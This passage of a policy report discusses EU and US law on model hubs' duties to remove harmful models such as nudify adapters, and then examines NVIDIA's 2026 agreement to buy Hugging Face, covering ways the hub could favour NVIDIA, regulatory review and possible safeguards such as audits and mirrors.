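The exception for testing also needs clarification. The recitals allow people to test whether a system complies with the ban on child abuse material, but only where national law has a "without right" defence, which permits otherwise illegal acts for legitimate reasons. A hub's moderators could therefore risk prosecution in some countries for testing that is legal in others.

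Violating the EU AI Act's prohibitions can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement of these prohibitions as highly fragmented. National authorities supervise most systems, while the Commission's AI Office is responsible for some, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the Office can take up to four months to say whether it will.

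### US law

American hosts have more protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from most claims about what their users upload, though not from federal criminal law or copyright claims. Hosts can keep a separate protection against copyright claims if they remove files after a valid notice. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, it has also required websites that mainly share users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law covers pictures and video, so the presenter could use it to have explicit sample pictures removed from the adapter's page, but it doesn't clearly cover the adapter itself. Any broader duty to remove models would probably face a constitutional challenge, because American courts have treated computer code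 as speech.

### Should hubs have more duties?

The case for giving hubs more duties is mainly practical. The presenter can't identify the hobbyist, who uses a pseudonym, or the people who download the adapter. The hub can remove the adapter in a minute, knows which account uploaded it, and can check whether the same person has uploaded others. Civitai's experience shows that a large hub can remove a whole category of models in about a week if its income depends on doing so.

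Removing a harmful model is valuable even when copies survive, because many people who would download an adapter from a well-known, searchable site won't look for it in a private chat group. The 5,000 models on Hugging Face show that some users will go to that trouble, and decentralized storage like OpenGradient's could make copies permanent. But these are better reasons for hubs to cooperate than to do nothing.

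The best argument against fining hubs that leave harmful models up is that they would remove too much. If a company risks a large fine for leaving a model up and nothing for taking it down, it will remove doubtful models without looking closely. Researchers need some harmful models, for example to train a filter that recognises fake nudes or to measure how easily people can strip out safeguards. Many of these researchers work at universities and couldn't afford to contest a removal.

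Removing an image model because it can produce nudes could also harm people who rely on it for medical or design products. Small hubs might ban all image models because they couldn't pay anyone to examine them.

Hubs should have stricter duties for models whose harmful purpose is clear from their name, description or promotion by the publisher. A deadline of 48 hours after a private report seems reasonable for these models, and the hub should share the hashes of what it removes with other hubs. General-purpose models that people can misuse need a slower procedure. The hub could first ask the publisher to add safeguards to the model or restrict access to it, and warn users who depend on it before the hub stops distributing it.

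Researchers should be able to apply for access to a removed model, with an outside body deciding who qualifies. For a model like GPT-4chan, this would have been better than disabling downloads for everyone. It would not work for models that contain or were built to produce child abuse material, which hubs should delete and report to the authorities.

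## Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

NVIDIA announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face. It may soon decide which models Hugging Face removes, recommends or runs. NVIDIA has the largest share of the AI chip market and publishes its own models on the hub, so it would own a service on which it also competes.

### Price and pledges

NVIDIA gives the price as $12,930,300,000. About $11.9 billion of this is cash for Hugging Face's shareholders, and up to $1 billion is equity meant to keep its employees, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), a machine-written summary of NVIDIA's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

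Outlook Business puts Hugging Face's annualised revenue at $150 million, so NVIDIA is paying about 86 times that. The hub's own earnings can hardly justify that price, so NVIDIA presumably expects to profit in other ways, for example by selling more chips to people who run open models.

According to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), the filing pledges that the platform will stay open, that people can keep uploading and downloading the models they choose, and that the hub will keep supporting other chipmakers' hardware. NVIDIA's announcement adds that developers will choose their own software frameworks, clouds and inference providers, and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face". Inside the Suits attributes this last promise only to Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive.

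Developers and rival chipmakers would find it hard to enforce any of these pledges. The SEC can punish a company for misleading investors, but a company that meant to keep a promise and later changed its mind usually hasn't misled anyone. The announcement also doesn't say how long the pledges last.

Huang resigned on 11 November 2026, and NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, is running the company until the board finds a successor. The pledges still stand, but the next chief executive may care less about open models than Huang, who had campaigned for them. In Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, promises to keep fighting for open-source AI whoever leads NVIDIA.

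NVIDIA also warned investors that governments might restrict open-source models and that this could affect the hub. If the US banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have to comply no matter who owned it. Informal pressure from the US government might work better on NVIDIA than on an independent Hugging Face, because NVIDIA needs export licences to sell its most advanced chips in China.

### The investment that Hugging Face refused

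In 2025, Hugging Face reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA. Outlook Business, citing the Financial Times, says the offer valued the company at $7 billion, so NVIDIA would have owned about 7%. Parsers VC's *Hugging Face Prioritizes Openness, Rejects Nvidia's $500M Bid* says Hugging Face wanted no dominant investor who could steer its decisions, because it had to serve NVIDIA's competitors impartially. Parsers VC is a second-hand source, but its account is consistent with Delangue's remark in HotHardware's *It's Official* that "concentration of power is the biggest risk in AI".

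NVIDIA already had a small stake in Hugging Face from 2023, and several of its competitors also had stakes. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) lists AMD, Intel and Qualcomm among the investors in the most recent funding round. They will receive part of the purchase price and lose whatever influence their shares gave them.

If a 7% stake threatened the hub's neutrality, full ownership threatens it much more. One difference is that Nvidia offered a far higher price the second time.

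### How an open hub could still favour NVIDIA

NVIDIA's pledges mostly protect people who make a deliberate choice, such as a developer who asks for an AMD chip. Many users take the first search result or the default setting, and NVIDIA could influence both without breaking its pledges.

If NVIDIA's language models moved from 12th place in the hub's search results to third, they would gain many users, even though every competing model remained available. The ranking formula could produce this change without mentioning NVIDIA, by giving extra weight to something that NVIDIA's models nearly always have, such as a version tuned for the company's chips.

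Researchers could detect this by recording search results every day and checking whether NVIDIA's models rank above others with similar downloads, likes and age. A lead might have an innocent explanation, such as good advertising, so a change after the takeover would be better evidence than the lead itself. If NVIDIA's models were on average two places ahead of comparable ones before the takeover and nine places ahead afterwards, Hugging Face should have to explain the seven-place increase. Researchers need to start recording before the deal closes, because old rankings are hard to reconstruct.

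Default settings can distort comparisons between chips. For example, an AMD chip might generate 60 tokens per second with the default settings of the Transformers library and 95 with better settings, while an NVIDIA chip generates 100 with either. A customer who tried both with the defaults would conclude that the AMD chip is 40% slower, though the difference is 5% with better settings. This could happen without bad intent if engineers mostly test the library on NVIDIA chips. Outside testers could run each new version on several makes of chip, once with the defaults and once with the best known settings, and publish the difference.

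Because the router picks the fastest inference provider by default, Hugging Face could change how it measures speed, for instance by using only short prompts, to move traffic towards providers that buy NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA also has close ties to one provider, Groq, whose technology it licensed and whose top executives it hired in a $20 billion deal, as Stan reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

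Outsiders can check the router by sending identical requests from several accounts and comparing its choices with the speeds the hub publishes. They should also measure the speeds themselves, in case the published ones are skewed. Checking would be easier if Hugging Face regularly published each provider's share of automatically routed traffic.

Hugging Face could favour NVIDIA by supporting its new hardware sooner. New chips and models often need changes to the Transformers library, and Hugging Face's staff decide when to accept those changes. If they approved NVIDIA's changes in two days and AMD's in three weeks, Hugging Face would still support AMD, as NVIDIA promised, but companies that want to run a new model on the day of its release would buy NVIDIA's chips. Hartford, whom Fortune (2026) interviewed, calls Transformers "the gatekeeper for model releases" and expects ownership to tilt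 it towards NVIDIA even without a conspiracy.

GitHub publicly records when changes are proposed and accepted, so anyone can compare the typical delay for each chipmaker, ideally among changes of similar size. In an article for SiliconANGLE, the analyst Kerravala also suggests watching whether rival chipmakers keep an equal place in the hub's documentation. Neither check would reveal whether NVIDIA's chip engineers had a head start from seeing new models privately. They might, because developers often show Hugging Face a model before its release so that Transformers can support it from the first day.

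Misuse of data would be the hardest form of favouritism to detect. Hugging Face can see which models its customers download. It also sells tools to organisations that develop closed AI systems, including chipmakers, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. NVIDIA's pledges on openness don't restrict how its staff use this information. If they noticed that a bank had started downloading models tuned for AMD chips, they could offer it a discount before it ordered from AMD, which would look to the bank like ordinary competition.

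An auditor could check which NVIDIA employees had opened customer records. Outside testers could also set up companies that download only models for rival chips, and see whether NVIDIA's sales staff get in touch.

### Why ownership changes the incentive

Competition authorities usually ask whether the owner of a platform could use it to harm competitors, whether the owner would profit from doing so, and whether customers would be worse off. The hub's size gives NVIDIA some ability to harm competitors. It is less obvious whether NVIDIA would profit from doing so.

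If favouring NVIDIA's chips drove away half of the hub's business, an independent Hugging Face would lose $75 million a year and get nothing in return. NVIDIA could make up that loss by selling 3,000 more processors a year, assuming it earned $25,000 on each, which is an invented figure.

Kerravala argues that NVIDIA has much more to lose than the hub's revenue, because it paid for trust and reach that it would lose by favouring its own chips on the platform. If doing so destroyed value equal to half the purchase price, or about $6.5 billion, NVIDIA would have to sell roughly 260,000 extra processors to break even. Banning rival chips would therefore be foolish, but NVIDIA could still profit from favouring its own so slightly that few people noticed or left.

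A similar concern helped stop NVIDIA's earlier attempt to buy Arm, which licenses chip designs to many of NVIDIA's competitors. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal in 2021, and NVIDIA abandoned it two months later.

### The Justice Department's questions

NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* carries a Reuters report of 28 October 2026. Two unnamed people told Reuters that US Justice Department officials had asked whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a basic channel for distributing AI, and how NVIDIA might use the hub to harm competitors or gain leverage. Officials also asked who competes with Hugging Face, presumably because NVIDIA could do much less harm if developers had alternatives. According to UA.News, CNBC separately reported that the department had requested information from NVIDIA.

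The department has been investigating NVIDIA's general business conduct for years. In its questions about Groq, it explored whether NVIDIA unfairly offered more of its AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. NVIDIA could use Hugging Face as similar leverage by offering a start-up a prominent place on the hub in return for a large chip order.

Officials have also examined NVIDIA's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. That deal led to similar worries and a similar promise of continued open access. How well SchedMD now serves users of other companies' chips may help predict how NVIDIA will treat Hugging Face.

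The department often questions companies about proposed mergers, so its questions do not mean it plans to sue. Mint calls them an investigation into the deal, which is stronger than Reuters' wording. The department does not appear to have announced a decision by mid-November.

The European Commission doesn't appear to have announced a review either. It normally examines a merger only if at least two of the companies each have EU sales above €100 million, and Hugging Face is probably too small. A member state that can review the deal under its own law could still refer it to the Commission. Italy did this in 2024 with NVIDIA's purchase of the software company Run:ai, which the Commission then approved. French authorities are investigating NVIDIA, but their case began before this deal.

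The UK's rules make a review easier. Since 2025, its Competition and Markets Authority has been able to review the purchase of even a small company if the buyer has a third of a UK market and UK sales above £350 million. NVIDIA may well meet both conditions.

### The case for the deal

NVIDIA says that its money, engineers and global reach can improve the hub's reliability, safety and model evaluation. The July intrusion showed that the hub needs these improvements. Hugging Face, with $150 million in revenue, can't easily pay for enough moderators, evaluators and security staff for millions of models. NVIDIA already signs the models in its catalogue, so it could help bring signing to Hugging Face.

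Hugging Face had turned down $500 million a year earlier, so it may not have needed to sell itself to get more money. According to SiliconANGLE, Salesforce had reportedly sought to buy it too. Salesforce sells business software, so it would have had less reason than Nvidia to favour one make of chip.

Delangue rejects the claim that the deal concentrates power. In Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*, he argues that companies selling access to closed models now have too much control and that a stronger Hugging Face would give them healthy competition. He may be right about models, but the Justice Department's questions also concern competition between NVIDIA and its rivals. The deal could help open models compete with closed ones and still make it harder for AMD to compete with NVIDIA.

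In ITPro's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face acquisition could pose a big threat to hyperscalers*, Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, says NVIDIA has good reason to keep the hub open to everyone because wider use of open models increases demand for AI hardware. This incentive is strong while most of that hardware comes from NVIDIA. It would weaken if competitors gained market share, because more of the new demand would go to them. NVIDIA would also have more reason to use the hub against them.

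Microsoft's purchase of GitHub in 2018 is an encouraging precedent. The European Commission approved it without conditions, partly because developers could move elsewhere if Microsoft made the site less open. GitHub still hosts the projects of Microsoft's competitors. Moving a popular model may be harder than moving a code project, because thousands of programs download it from Hugging Face by name.

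### Possible safeguards

| Safeguard | Main cost | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding merger conditions | A monitor's fees, and slower changes to the hub | The authority that set them, through the courts |
| Independent board | NVIDIA gives up some decisions | The board's members, if NVIDIA can't dismiss them |
| Foundation | NVIDIA gives up whatever it transfers, and somebody has to fund it | The foundation's directors |
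| Published ranking rules | Publishers can manipulate the rankings more easily | EU regulators, in part |
| Outside audit | Fees, and access to confidential records | Whoever appoints the auditor |
| Mirrors | Storage and, above all, downloads | Nobody needs to, if licences allow copying |
| Data export | Engineering work | Customers with a contractual or legal right to their data |

Binding conditions would turn NVIDIA's promises into legal duties. The Justice Department can impose them only by winning in court or reaching a settlement that a judge approves. It reached such a settlement in 2011, when Google bought ITA, whose flight-search software Google's competitors used. For five years, Google had to keep licensing the software and prevent its own staff from misusing competitors' confidential information.

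A similar settlement could bar NVIDIA's chip and sales staff from seeing Hugging Face's customer data. It could also set the same deadline for reviewing software changes from every chipmaker. A requirement of "equal treatment" alone would be too vague, because NVIDIA could nearly always find a technical reason for a delay.

An independent board could decide disputes about ranking, routing and removal. Its members would need fixed terms and a budget that NVIDIA couldn't cut, or they would have little power to overrule the company. Kerravala asks whether Hugging Face's team will keep the right to decide the hub's policies. Keeping that right would be valuable, but the team would still work for NVIDIA.

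NVIDIA is unlikely to give the whole hub to a foundation after paying nearly $13 billion for it. It could more easily transfer the Transformers library, as Meta did with PyTorch in 2022. Engineers from several chipmakers could then review its changes, which would address much of the concern about defaults and new hardware. NVIDIA would keep the website, so the transfer would not affect ranking, routing or customer data.

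The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain the main factors in their rankings. A general explanation wouldn't reveal a small bonus for NVIDIA's models, but publishing the exact formula would help attackers like those who inflated the fake OpenAI repository's downloads and likes. Hugging Face could publish the main factors and every change to them, and let an auditor inspect the formula.

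The auditor could check the router at the same time as the records of who viewed customer data. Five full-time auditors at $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year, less than 1% of Hugging Face's revenue. NVIDIA should pay the auditors but not choose them. If no authority makes the audit a condition of the merger, large customers could demand an audit in their contracts.

Mirrors would reduce the harm if all of these measures failed. Storing copies costs much less than delivering them. If the 10,000 most important models averaged 20 gigabytes, storing them would take 200 terabytes and cost about $4,000 a month at $20 per terabyte. Serving 10,000 downloads a day would mean sending out 200 terabytes daily, which would cost about $300,000 a month at $50 per terabyte. A university could therefore keep an emergency archive, but a working alternative needs a large sponsor. Dai suggests that NVIDIA's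 competitors might invest in independent repositories.

Software already exists for copying repositories in bulk and switching to a mirror. But a mirror's operator can't lawfully copy every model, because some licences forbid it and gated models require the publisher's permission.

A mirror of only the files would also lose much of what makes the hub useful, such as discussions, evaluation results and records of which models were derived from which. Hugging Face should let anyone export the public part of this information in bulk, without users' personal details. The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers the right to move their data to another provider, and it probably covers private repositories on Hugging Face's paid hosting. Customers outside the EU should ask for the same right in their contracts before the deal closes, while Hugging Face still has to worry about losing them.
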